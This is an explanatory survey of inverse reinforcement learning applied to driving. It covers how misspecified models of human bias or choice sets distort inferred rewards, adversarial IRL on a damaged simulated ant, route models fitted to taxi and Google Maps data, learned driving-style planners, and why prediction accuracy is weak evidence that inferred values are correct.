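Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on Alice's choices with two models. The first assumed softmax choice with an unknown amount of noise. After Alice had waited six days, this model gave a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the work it takes. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate of $R$ returned almost to its starting point, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and never gave a high probability to the task being worth so little to her.

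The better model avoided a confident mistake, but it did not establish that Alice cared. Steinhardt and Evans also stipulated her choices instead of generating them from a particular value of $R$, so we can't measure how far off either estimate was. Their example shows that the usual model can be confidently wrong about a common kind of behaviour. A driver who always moves over for her exit at the last possible moment would present the same difficulty, because for most of the approach the softmax model would treat her as someone who doesn't want to leave the motorway.

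### When a short-sighted driver reveals more

Chan and colleagues gave simulated demonstrators a wider range of biases. Some overestimated their control over chance events, some were optimistic or pessimistic, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Biased demonstrators were often easier to learn from than rational ones, contrary to what the researchers expected.

In one driving experiment, a car has to merge into the right lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping up its own speed. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the weight on speed takes one of four values. When the simulated driver plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so her driving reveals almost nothing about it. When she plans only three or five steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she goes off the road to overtake the front car, which reveals her preference for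 speed.

The researchers used two inference methods and told both how far ahead the driver planned. They scored the first, Bayesian IRL, by its *log loss*, the average negative log-probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better, and giving the four rewards equal probability scores $\log 4=1.386$. The second method returned a single set of weights for a driver with one particular reward. The researchers measured how closely the direction of these weights matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. They also measured how well a car would drive using the weights, with 1 for the best possible trajectory and 0 for going straight ahead at constant speed.

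| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Match of the weights | Performance with the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

In the last row, the inferred weights are far from the true ones, yet the car achieves 86% of the possible improvement over going straight ahead. Of the first two rows, the one with more accurate weights has worse driving. A good driving score is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. The search for weights started from the true ones to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution, so in the last row it moved away from them.

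Chan and colleagues found similar results in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions each. With 30 recorded steps, a biased demonstrator revealed more about the reward than a rational one at some strength of every kind of bias except one based on prospect theory (an account of how people perceive gains and losses).

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the bias. When the researchers instead assumed softmax choice for biased demonstrators, the results could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. In one of their grid examples, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. An analyst who thinks she considered both will conclude that the distant reward can't be much larger.

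The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, still gave much better results than assuming softmax choice. The researchers also suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task, to reveal more. This might suit a robot arm, but in the merging experiment the informative demonstrations are those where the car leaves the road.

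### Options the demonstrator didn't consider

An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had, as with the driver whose trailer kept her from overtaking. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested the effect on simulated grids where an agent must reach a goal and may cross lava on the way. The true reward penalises lava and every step. A simulated person picks the best route from her own set of options, and a robot infers her reward while assuming a different set.

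The experiments measured *regret*, the true reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one. A negative value means the mistake happened to help. The table gives averages over 24 randomly generated cases of each kind.

| Was the best route open to the person? | Robot's assumed set, compared with hers | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
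| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often behaved just as well with the wrong set. The first two rows mirror each other because the person picks the same route from either set. Swapping her set with the robot's therefore turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

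The last row contains some very large losses, up to about 25 points. In one such example, the person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes a set of options that leaves out her other route and includes several shorter ones with less lava. Her choice is the worst in that set, so the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava. An analyst could make the same mistake about a driver whose satnav offered her only two congested roads. If he assumed that she had rejected several clear roads, he would conclude that she prefers congestion.

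Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst case less likely. They acknowledge that sampling the sets at random isn't realistic, so the averages don't measure how often such mistakes occur with people. They also tried one plausible human bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal. On that grid, a route that stops short of the goal would have avoided the lava altogether, and the robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected it. The regret was 0.67.

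### How much a small error matters

These experiments use fairly large mistakes. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model of the driver leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the model error by the *KL divergence*, the average log-probability the analyst loses by predicting the driver's actions with the model instead of her actual probabilities.

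In the worst case, a nearly correct model of the driver can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. Suppose the actions are pedal pressures, which can take any value in a range, and the recording contains a pressure of 31.27%. A driver could behave almost exactly as the model predicts, except that under her true reward function her probability density has an extremely narrow spike at 31.27%. The spike is too narrow to affect the KL divergence much. But the analyst fits the reward weights using only the densities at the recorded pressures, so ignoring such spikes can completely change which weights fit best. Hong and colleagues prove that for any recording and any assumed model, there is a driver of this kind for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible settings of those parameters.

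They consider such a driver unlikely, because her spikes have to fall exactly on the recorded actions and she would hardly ever press the pedal at 31.26%. Their main result excludes her. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the driver's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

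The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. If $c$ is 0.25 and the model loses 0.01 per action, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, so the typical error is at most 0.28 points.

The result assumes that the true parameters are identifiable and that $c$ is greater than zero for every state and action. The condition on $c$ roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this natural-sounding condition fails. It also fails for the overtaking model, because choices at any one delay can't determine both weights. The researchers suspect a weaker condition would be enough.

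The KL divergence in this bound compares the driver with the model at her *true* reward, which the analyst doesn't know, so it differs from the predictive fit he can measure. In the sightline example, the measured fit was perfect, but with her true weights the same model predicts that she stays 50% of the time on the 10-second roads. She actually stays 24% of the time there, which gives a divergence of 0.14.

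Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence when the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that slight errors in either can make the inferred reward useless, because that proof relies on different reward functions predicting the same behaviour, which Hong and colleagues assume does not happen. Their limit can be loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 3.6. A model could satisfy it while giving a probability of only 3% to an action the expert always takes.

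Their simulations are more encouraging than the limits. On three small grids, the demonstrator could take a nearby reward of 1 or follow a longer route past lava to a goal whose value the analyst had to infer. She either underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted, while the analyst assumed softmax choice without either bias. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, the analyst had to infer the pad's position. The demonstrator misjudged the effect of the thrusters or was still learning to play. In all these cases, when the demonstrator's behaviour diverged only slightly from the analyst's model of it, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

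The researchers then collected data from ten people playing a simplified version of the game. In this rare case, the demonstrators are human and the experimenter has good reason to think she knows their goal. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players. They started with a model that assumed near-perfect play, and as they mixed more of this policy into the model, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

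Researchers studying a real driver don't have the policies she would follow under every possible reward function, so they can't mix those policies into a model. Each of these experiments also had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The difficulties with the expert driver mostly come from trade-offs between weights, where an error in one can hide an error in another.

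### Learning the biases from the data

An analyst might try to learn a bias from the demonstrations, since leaving it out does so much damage. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) by training a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator turns a reward function into actions.

Learning the demonstrator's planning method could give a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a network can only approximate exact planning, and the loss from this approximation was much larger than the gain. Chan and colleagues found that a perfect model of the bias would help a lot, so better networks might improve the estimates.

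Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone doesn't separate a person's biases from her values, which suggests a limit to this. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues used demonstrations from several similar tasks and still concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

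### Separating the reward from the conditions

The experiments so far test whether the inferred reward is close to the true one. Others change the conditions and check whether an agent that maximises the inferred reward still does what the expert would have wanted. The best-known of these compares two methods that train one neural network against another.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, repeats three steps:

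1. Let the current policy drive in a simulator and record what it does.
2. Train a second network, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability $D(s,a)$ that a given state and action came from the expert and not from the policy.
3. Use reinforcement learning to update the policy, giving it a higher reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

If $d_E(s,a)$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy does, the best possible discriminator is

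$$D(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

For example, if the expert brakes at a near gap in 6% of samples and the policy does so in 2%, the discriminator outputs $D=0.75$, and the policy learns to brake there more often. Once the two match everywhere, $D$ is 0.5 for every state and action, so the discriminator provides no information about what the expert prefers. Its scores during training depend on how often the expert reaches each state, and therefore on the conditions in which she drove. Rawat and Rust conclude that a reward derived from these scores can fail in a new environment.

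Fu, Luo and Levine designed *adversarial IRL* to avoid this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They give the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5, so $e^{f}=\pi(a\mid s)$ and $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This is the log-policy reward that always fits. But the method splits $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping potential $h$, and keeps only $g$. The potential $h$ is meant to absorb whatever depends on the recorded conditions. If outcomes are certain, and both $g$ and the true reward depend only on the state, then $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant when training succeeds completely.

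Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that had learned to run forward. They inferred a reward function from its running, disabled two of its legs, and retrained it with the inferred reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeats the test, disables the front two legs and explains that the damaged ant can't move sideways. It has to find a new gait to go forward, so copying the old movements doesn't help.

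The damaged ant learned to crawl forward using a state-only reward from adversarial IRL. A policy trained with GAIL and moved directly to the damaged ant scored −58.8 on the true task, which Rawat and Rust describe as complete failure. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial IRL because its ant could practise with the damaged body while the GAIL policy was not retrained, but making such practice possible is the reason for wanting a reward function.

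Fu and colleagues also inferred a reward from an agent crossing a maze, then moved the wall. Only the state-only version of adversarial IRL consistently reached the goal. When the reward could also depend on actions, it favoured the original path, which the wall now blocked. The shaped reward in the wet-road example had the same fault.

*f-IRL* (2020) repeated the ant test with the original environment code and 16 demonstrations, but could not match the reported performance of adversarial IRL. Its own method did produce a crawling gait, with the ant using its two disabled legs as supports. The finding that an inferred reward can transfer to a damaged body therefore doesn't depend on adversarial IRL alone.

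The conditions of the proof suit the ant better than a driver. Running forward depends mostly on the body's position and speed, so a state-only reward can describe it well. An expert driver may dislike harsh braking in itself, and the result of her braking depends on what the van does. Rawat and Rust note that the division between $g$ and $h$ is only approximate in such cases. The ant's score measures how well it runs with the inferred reward, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that extracting the exact reward is difficult in such complex environments.

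Rawat and Rust report a further limitation that Kang and colleagues identified in 2025. Methods like GAIL, which match how often the expert visits each situation, can't determine the values of actions in situations she never visits. If she never follows a van at 5 metres, we can't infer from her driving how bad that would be. Kang and colleagues' method determines these values by assuming the reward of one anchor action.

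## Reward functions fitted to recorded human driving

A real driver's true reward weights are unknown, so researchers who fit reward functions to recorded driving usually test them by holding back some of the recordings and measuring how closely the fitted model reproduces them. Some of these studies model how people choose a route, and others model how they control the car over the next few seconds.

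### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers, whose GPS devices logged over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They cut the logs into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% of them, mostly short, noisy or circular ones. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

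The state is the road segment the taxi is on, and the actions are the turns available at the end of that segment. Twenty-two features count the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each type. All 25 drivers share one set of weights. In the test, the model receives the start and destination of each trip and predicts the route between them.

| Model | Average share of the distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of the distance |
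|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian IRL's choice model, best route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The figure people usually quote from this study, nearly 80%, comes from the first column. It is the average share of a trip's distance that the model predicted correctly, not the share of trips. A prediction that matches eight miles of a ten-mile trip scores 80%. By the stricter measure in the second column, the model got 53% of trips right. For both figures to hold, its predictions for the other 47% of trips must have matched between 55% and 66% of the distance on average.

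Much of the score also comes from assuming that drivers take the fastest route. A rule that always picks that route, with no information about these drivers, already matches 72% of the distance. The weights in the third row were fitted on the assumption that drivers choose turn by turn, as in Bayesian IRL, and score one point less than maximum entropy. The gap is statistically significant, so maximum entropy forecasts these routes slightly better, but both sets of weights could still be wrong about the drivers' trade-offs.

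Ziebart and colleagues express the learned costs in seconds of motorway driving. Besides the costs for different roads and turns, they find a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalises routes with many short roads. This fixed cost may reflect travel time rather than a dislike of complicated routes, because a new segment often means a junction where the taxi has to slow down or wait, and none of the features measures that delay.

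*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a second paper on the same drivers, added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate cost for each road segment. The researchers asked the drivers what influenced their routes and used some of the answers, such as accidents and the time of day, to choose features. This time they fitted the model to 80% of the trips. It matched 82.6% of the distance and got 61.0% of trips right by the 90% standard. At junctions, it predicted the correct turn 93.2% of the time. Accuracy over trips is lower because errors accumulate. If each prediction were correct 93.2% of the time independently of the others, ten in a row would all be correct only 49% of the time.

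Ziebart and colleagues test predictions because, they say, the quality of a recommended route is difficult to assess. They also say that their method learns "the metric that the driver is actually trying to optimize", but the test supports the weaker claim that the learned costs can be used to predict where these taxis go.

The weights may not describe any single driver, which is one reason to doubt the stronger claim. Suppose half the drivers always take the motorway and the other half always avoid it. A model that gives them all the same weights will represent taxi drivers as indifferent to motorways. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years, and passengers may have chosen some of the routes. Fitting separate weights for each driver would help account for differences between drivers, but the GPS log doesn't record what passengers said.

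### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted reward functions with up to 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on a network of 200 million road segments. The input features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type.

At this scale, the full maximum-entropy calculation is very slow, because it has to add up all possible routes to each destination. Their alternative, *receding-horizon inverse planning*, does this only for the next $H$ turns:

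1. For the current reward function, find the best route from every road segment to the destination with an ordinary shortest-path algorithm.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, apply the softmax formula $H$ times, working backwards as in maximum-entropy IRL.
3. Predict the trip by making softmax choices for $H$ turns and then following the best route.
4. Change the reward function so that the predicted roads and turns come closer to the recorded ones, and repeat.

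With $H=0$, the model driver always follows the best route, and the method reduces to maximum-margin planning. With $H=1$ it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on $H$ it becomes maximum-entropy IRL. In the earlier example, two of the three equally good routes begin on the same road. If those two separate within the horizon, the model gives each of the three routes a third of the probability, as maximum-entropy IRL does. Otherwise it gives half to the route that begins on a different road, as Bayesian IRL does.

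A horizon of ten turns gave the most accurate routes and took much less training time than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also consider every route over the next few turns and only approximate what comes later. This is plausible, but their accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because three different models of how people plan fit the held-out trips almost equally well. With the largest reward function, the receding horizon model predicted 50.3% of car trips exactly, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy and 49.9% for Bayesian IRL.

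The paper reports that route quality, measured by how often the model's top route exactly matches the driven route, improved by 16–24%. Worldwide, the model matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that uses travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, a relative gain of 16%. Overlap with the driven route, which gives credit for partial matches, rose by only about 4%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and it covers only nine test cities because the researchers had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

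The results for cars in those nine cities show where the improvement comes from. All the fitted rewards in this table use the receding-horizon method.

| Reward function | Exact matches | Average negative log-probability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.6 |
| One parameter for each road segment | 49.3% | 26.7 |
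| Neural network plus one parameter for each segment | 50.3% | 2.9 |

Most of the gain comes from giving each road segment its own parameter. This parameter can capture that people use Mill Lane more than its features would suggest, but not why, and it doesn't help with a newly opened road. The reward function in the fourth row is also odd because it picks the right route more often than the weighted sum but gives the recorded trips far lower probabilities. An engineer who wants good routes would prefer it, but the usual IRL principle of maximising the probability of the data favours the weighted sum. Neither measure of predictive fit shows how close a reward function is to what people want.

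Some of the largest parameters correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a stretch with flexible posts as drivable, and the model learned a large negative reward for it. These corrections improve the routes, but the Nottingham reward doesn't mean that drivers like the gated road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

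A more serious problem is that the trips come from people who were using the app's navigation. Suppose two routes take equally long and the app always suggests the first. If 70% of users follow the suggestion without thinking and the rest split evenly, 85% of trips will use the first route. A softmax model fitted to these trips will assign the first route a reward $\log(85/15) \approx 1.7$ points higher, although no user prefers either route. Its forecast that 85% will take the first route is correct only while the app keeps suggesting it, because 85% would take the second if the app suggested that instead.

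Traffic causes a similar difficulty. The model used fixed predictions of travel time based on past traffic, but a driver could see the queue ahead. If she turned into a side street to avoid it, the model may fit her choice as a preference for side streets. This is the sightline problem from the overtaking example, with congestion as the missing variable. The held-out trips may not reveal it, because they come from the same two weeks as the training trips and the same jams may recur.

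To measure preferences, the researchers would have to separate the user's choice from the app's recommendation. They could, for example, randomly swap the order of two nearly equal suggestions and see how many people still drive the same route. That still wouldn't show whether people who ignore the app have information the app lacks.

### Driving styles and on-road planners

A motion planner decides how hard a car brakes and how much room it leaves. Engineers traditionally tune its reward function by hand, which is slow, and a change that improves driving in one situation often worsens it in another. In 2015, Kuderer and colleagues proposed learning driving styles from demonstrations instead.

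In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward function to recordings of a human driver for a Volkswagen prototype. The prototype's planner generates a large set of possible manoeuvres, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, and chooses the one with the highest reward among those that satisfy separate constraints. The reward is a weighted sum of features, computed from inputs such as the distances to the lane centre and the road edge. The researchers learned the weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They report that these weights did better than weights that experts had tuned by hand.

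"Better" partly means closer to the human's trajectory. The researchers also compare the value of the planner's driving with the value of the human's driving. But these values depend on the reward function used to calculate them, and nobody knows the human's reward function. Halving all the weights in the fitted reward would halve the difference in value without changing the best manoeuvre. The recordings come from static scenes with object recognition switched off, so the fitted weights contain no information about how much room the driver would leave for a cyclist.

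According to Rosbach and colleagues, an advantage of their method is that it can produce different reward functions for different driving environments. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) likewise adapts the reward to the situation. This is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to infer what the driver values. She may want different things in a car park and on a main road, or she may want the same thing in both while the weights change to make up for a feature missing from the reward function.

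A similar ambiguity arises within one person's driving. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) recorded people in a driving simulator and inferred a distribution of cost functions for each driver. The distribution reproduced each person's driving better than a single fixed cost function did. The spread could mean that a driver's priorities vary from moment to moment, but a model with fixed priorities and a better account of what the driver noticed might explain the same variation.

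Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, tried to infer from real traffic data what human drivers try to optimise, so that automated cars could optimise it too. As their main evidence, they report that their algorithm predicts driving more accurately, trains faster and generalises better than other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms.

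The most ambitious of these planners drove a car through heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, at the company Motional, fitted their model to about 556 hours of recordings by skilled drivers, cut into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds. They mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well, so they removed scenarios with lane changes. The planner works in stages:

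1. It generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories along the route, with accelerations ranging from hard braking to moderate speeding up.
2. A *safety filter* removes every trajectory that could leave the car with no way to avoid a collision, given some assumptions about how other road users will move.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

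The network's inputs include the time to a collision, the gap and relative speed to the car ahead, and how abruptly the acceleration changes. Phan-Minh and colleagues train it with a version of maximum-entropy IRL.

Because of the filter, the learned reward is never used to choose between a clearly dangerous trajectory and a slow one. If the car avoids a crash on the Strip, the filter may be the reason, so a good safety record doesn't show that the network learned how much the expert cares about crashes. Hu and colleagues report that this arrangement is common, with learned methods handling higher-level decisions and conventional ones acting as a safeguard below them. The safeguard is a good reason to trust the car more and to be careful about interpreting its reward function as a set of values.

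The training formula is another reason to interpret the scores with care. If $P$ is the probability the model gives to the expert's trajectory, the plain method maximises $\log P$. Phan-Minh and colleagues multiply each term by $(1-P)^2$, so that rare cases the model predicts badly count for more. For the driver who stays behind a slow car 80% of the time, the plain method would predict 80% and infer that staying is worth 1.39 points more to her than overtaking. With the extra factor, the best-scoring prediction is about 63%, which implies a difference of only 0.52 points. Staying behind the car still scores higher than overtaking, so a planner that picks the best option will do the same thing. But anyone who used the scores to judge how strongly she prefers to stay would underestimate her preference by more than half.

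Phan-Minh and colleagues also removed one feature at a time and let the planner drive for ten seconds in replayed scenarios, where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In five of the six cases, the car's path moved further from the expert's and its safety score fell. The two measures disagreed only when the feature for abrupt changes in acceleration was removed.

| | Distance from the expert's path (lower is closer) | Safety score | Tailgating |
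|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 2.29 | 0.925 | 0.015 |
| Without the abruptness feature | 2.20 | 0.863 | 0.029 |

Without this feature, the car followed the expert's path slightly more closely but tailgated about twice as much. An engineer who chose the model that stayed closest to the expert would therefore have picked the less safe one. The difference in how closely they followed the path is small and could be due to chance. Both safety scores may also be too low, since a replayed car behind does not brake when the planner slows down.

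### Inferring how considerate a driver is

Some recent work infers a social preference from traffic footage. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, use *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own interests against those of others. They represent it as an angle $\alpha$ in the reward function

$$R_\alpha = R_{\text{own}}\cos\alpha + R_{\text{group}}\sin\alpha.$$

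An angle describes how much weight a driver gives her own reward relative to the group's. It is 0° for a purely selfish driver, 45° for one who weights both equally, and 90° for a purely altruistic one. The driver's own reward falls with things like hard acceleration or straying from her preferred speed, while the group reward rises with safe gaps and with lane changes that the researchers define as considerate.

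The data come from two public collections of motorway traffic, NGSIM from the United States and highD from Germany. The model uses three seconds of a vehicle's motion to infer its driver's angle by Bayesian IRL, and predicts the next five seconds. A second model generates trajectories using the inferred angle and the automated car's planned path.

On held-out NGSIM clips, the predicted positions were off by 0.28 metres on average, compared with 0.35 metres for the best of six other methods. A comparison with versions of the same model that give every driver the same fixed angle is more informative.

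| Angle | Average error, NGSIM | Average error, highD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| 90° for everyone | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Inferred for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Inferring the angle improves the prediction by 3 or 4 centimetres over treating everyone as moderately cooperative. The inferred angle therefore contains some useful information about what a vehicle will do next, but this improvement doesn't show whether that information concerns the driver's social preferences.

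Zhou and colleagues' own case study makes this doubtful. A driver travelling at 16 metres per second tries to merge into a lane where another is moving at 7. Both start with an angle near 0°. The slower driver's angle soon climbs to about 135°, which the researchers interpret as strong altruism because she is making room. After the merge ends, at about six seconds, she speeds up and her angle drops towards 22.5°. Meanwhile, the merging driver's angle rises to about 135° as he accelerates into the open road.

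People's concern for others probably doesn't change this much in six seconds, and the paper assumes that it stays constant over short interactions. The value of 135° is also strange because its cosine is −0.71, so according to the formula the driver would be trying to make herself worse off. One passage describes a starting distribution limited to angles between 0° and 90°, which would rule out 135° whatever the evidence, though the summary of the algorithm allows the full circle.

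A simpler explanation is that the angle summarises how the car has just been moving. The slower car may have been held up by traffic ahead, which would have given its driver no opportunity to be selfish. One test would be to give drivers the standard psychological measure, in which people divide resources between themselves and others, and compare the result with the angle inferred from their driving. *SocialTraj* reports only trajectory errors as evidence, and a summary of recent motion would reduce these whether or not it reflected the driver's attitude to other people.

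### When a reward that predicts well is good enough

Many uses of these models don't require the driver's true reward function. A navigation app has to offer routes that people are happy to drive, and the correction in Nottingham produces such routes even though it is an inaccurate description of what people want. An in-car system that warns about an accident ahead only has to infer whether the driver is heading towards it.

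Fitting a reward function can help even when the only goal is to predict what drivers will do. Using taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues compared their IRL model with one that counts which way drivers turned at each junction on previous trips to the same area. The counting model predicted 85.8% of turns when the whole city counted as one destination. When the map was divided into four million small areas, its accuracy fell to 59.3% despite the more precise destination, because hardly any previous trips had gone to the same area. The IRL model, without traffic or time of day, used the exact destination and predicted 91.0%. It could do this because a penalty for left turns learned from trips to the airport also applies to trips to the stadium.

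Google's engineers have an even stronger reason to use a reward function instead of storing the right turns directly. On a network with 200 million segments and about three turns at the end of each, a table of rewards has 600 million entries. A table of the right turn for every combination of segment and destination would have 40 quadrillion. With a reward function, the app can store one number per turn and use a fast search algorithm to find a route when someone requests it. This works whether or not the numbers represent anyone's preferences.

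There is also a theoretical argument for tolerating some error in the learned score. Abbeel and Ng showed that a policy that matches the expert's feature totals does as well as she does, whatever weights she gives those features. On the Strip, the safety filter has already removed the worst options, so a moderate error in the score may lead to slightly awkward braking rather than a crash.

All of these arguments depend on conditions staying roughly as they were in the recordings. Barnes and colleagues found that reward functions fitted in one region predicted less well in others, which they attribute to local preferences. Another possible explanation is that the same feature means different things in different places. For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h is a good guide to travel time in one city and a poor one in another. In either case, the engineer should fit a separate model for each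 region, as Barnes and colleagues did, and doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

Conditions also change within a region, but she can refit the model when they do. If someone starts locking the gate in Nottingham, drivers will turn back, and refitting on the new trips will lower the reward for that segment. This works as long as the drivers' behaviour is independent of the model. It would fail for the two equally fast routes, where most people drive whichever one the app suggests. If the app used the fitted reward to choose its suggestions, it would keep suggesting the first route, and each new batch of trips would appear to confirm that people prefer it.

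## Driving tests of systems trained to predict the expert's actions

An *open-loop test* measures how well a system predicts the expert's actions in held-out recordings, which don't change in response to its predictions. If the system would have steered into a ditch, that counts as one wrong prediction, and the next prediction starts from the expert's recorded position in the lane. In a *closed-loop test*, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and has to continue from wherever its own actions have taken it. Researchers can then compare its prediction error with its collisions, progress and rule-keeping.

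Most of the systems in these tests learned by behavioural cloning or a similar method, so they have no reward function. The tests can show that a system that predicts the expert well may drive badly, but not whether a system has inferred the expert's values correctly. They are still relevant to inferring values, because if a system can predict well despite a tendency to crash, it can also predict well despite a wrong trade-off between risk and delay.

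In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared prediction error with driving quality in CARLA, a simulator of urban driving. They trained a varied set of neural networks to predict an expert program's steering angle from camera images, and left the pedals to the expert program. Each network then attempted 25 trips. Prediction error was only weakly correlated with driving quality. Two networks with the same error could differ dramatically in how well they drove, and a network with very low error could drive catastrophically badly.

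One reason is that an average ignores the order in which errors occur. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres travels at 25 metres per second, and a system holds the front wheels 0.1 degrees too far to the left. After two seconds, the car is about 80 centimetres off course, roughly the space between a car and its lane marking. A second system has the same average error on a recording, but its 0.1-degree errors alternate between left and right every tenth of a second. After two seconds, its car is about 4 centimetres off course.

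The researchers therefore tried measures that add up errors over several steps or give more weight to errors at high speed. These measures correlated with driving performance over 60% more strongly than the usual squared error did. Testing predictions on images from cameras angled to the side also helped, probably because these images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course.

### How small mistakes grow

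*Compounding error* is the tendency of a cloned policy's mistakes to grow because, as *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) explains, the policy never learned how to recover. It works like this:

1. The system makes a small steering error and drifts towards the edge of the lane.
2. The expert rarely drifted that far, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back.
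3. The system's next prediction is less reliable, and may take the car further off course.
4. The new situation is even less like the recordings, so the next prediction is worse again.

Suppose two systems each make ten decisions a second and get one in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations, so both are 99.99% accurate on the expert's recordings. A ten-minute trip has 6,000 decisions. The first system always recovers at once, so it makes an average of 0.6 wrong decisions per trip. The second system's first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later decision wrong, so it averages about 1,500.

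For a trip of $T$ decisions, when the error rate $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/T$, the worst-case average number of wrong decisions is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. Doubling the length of a short trip therefore roughly quadruples this number. Real systems recover from some of their mistakes, so they fall between the two cases.

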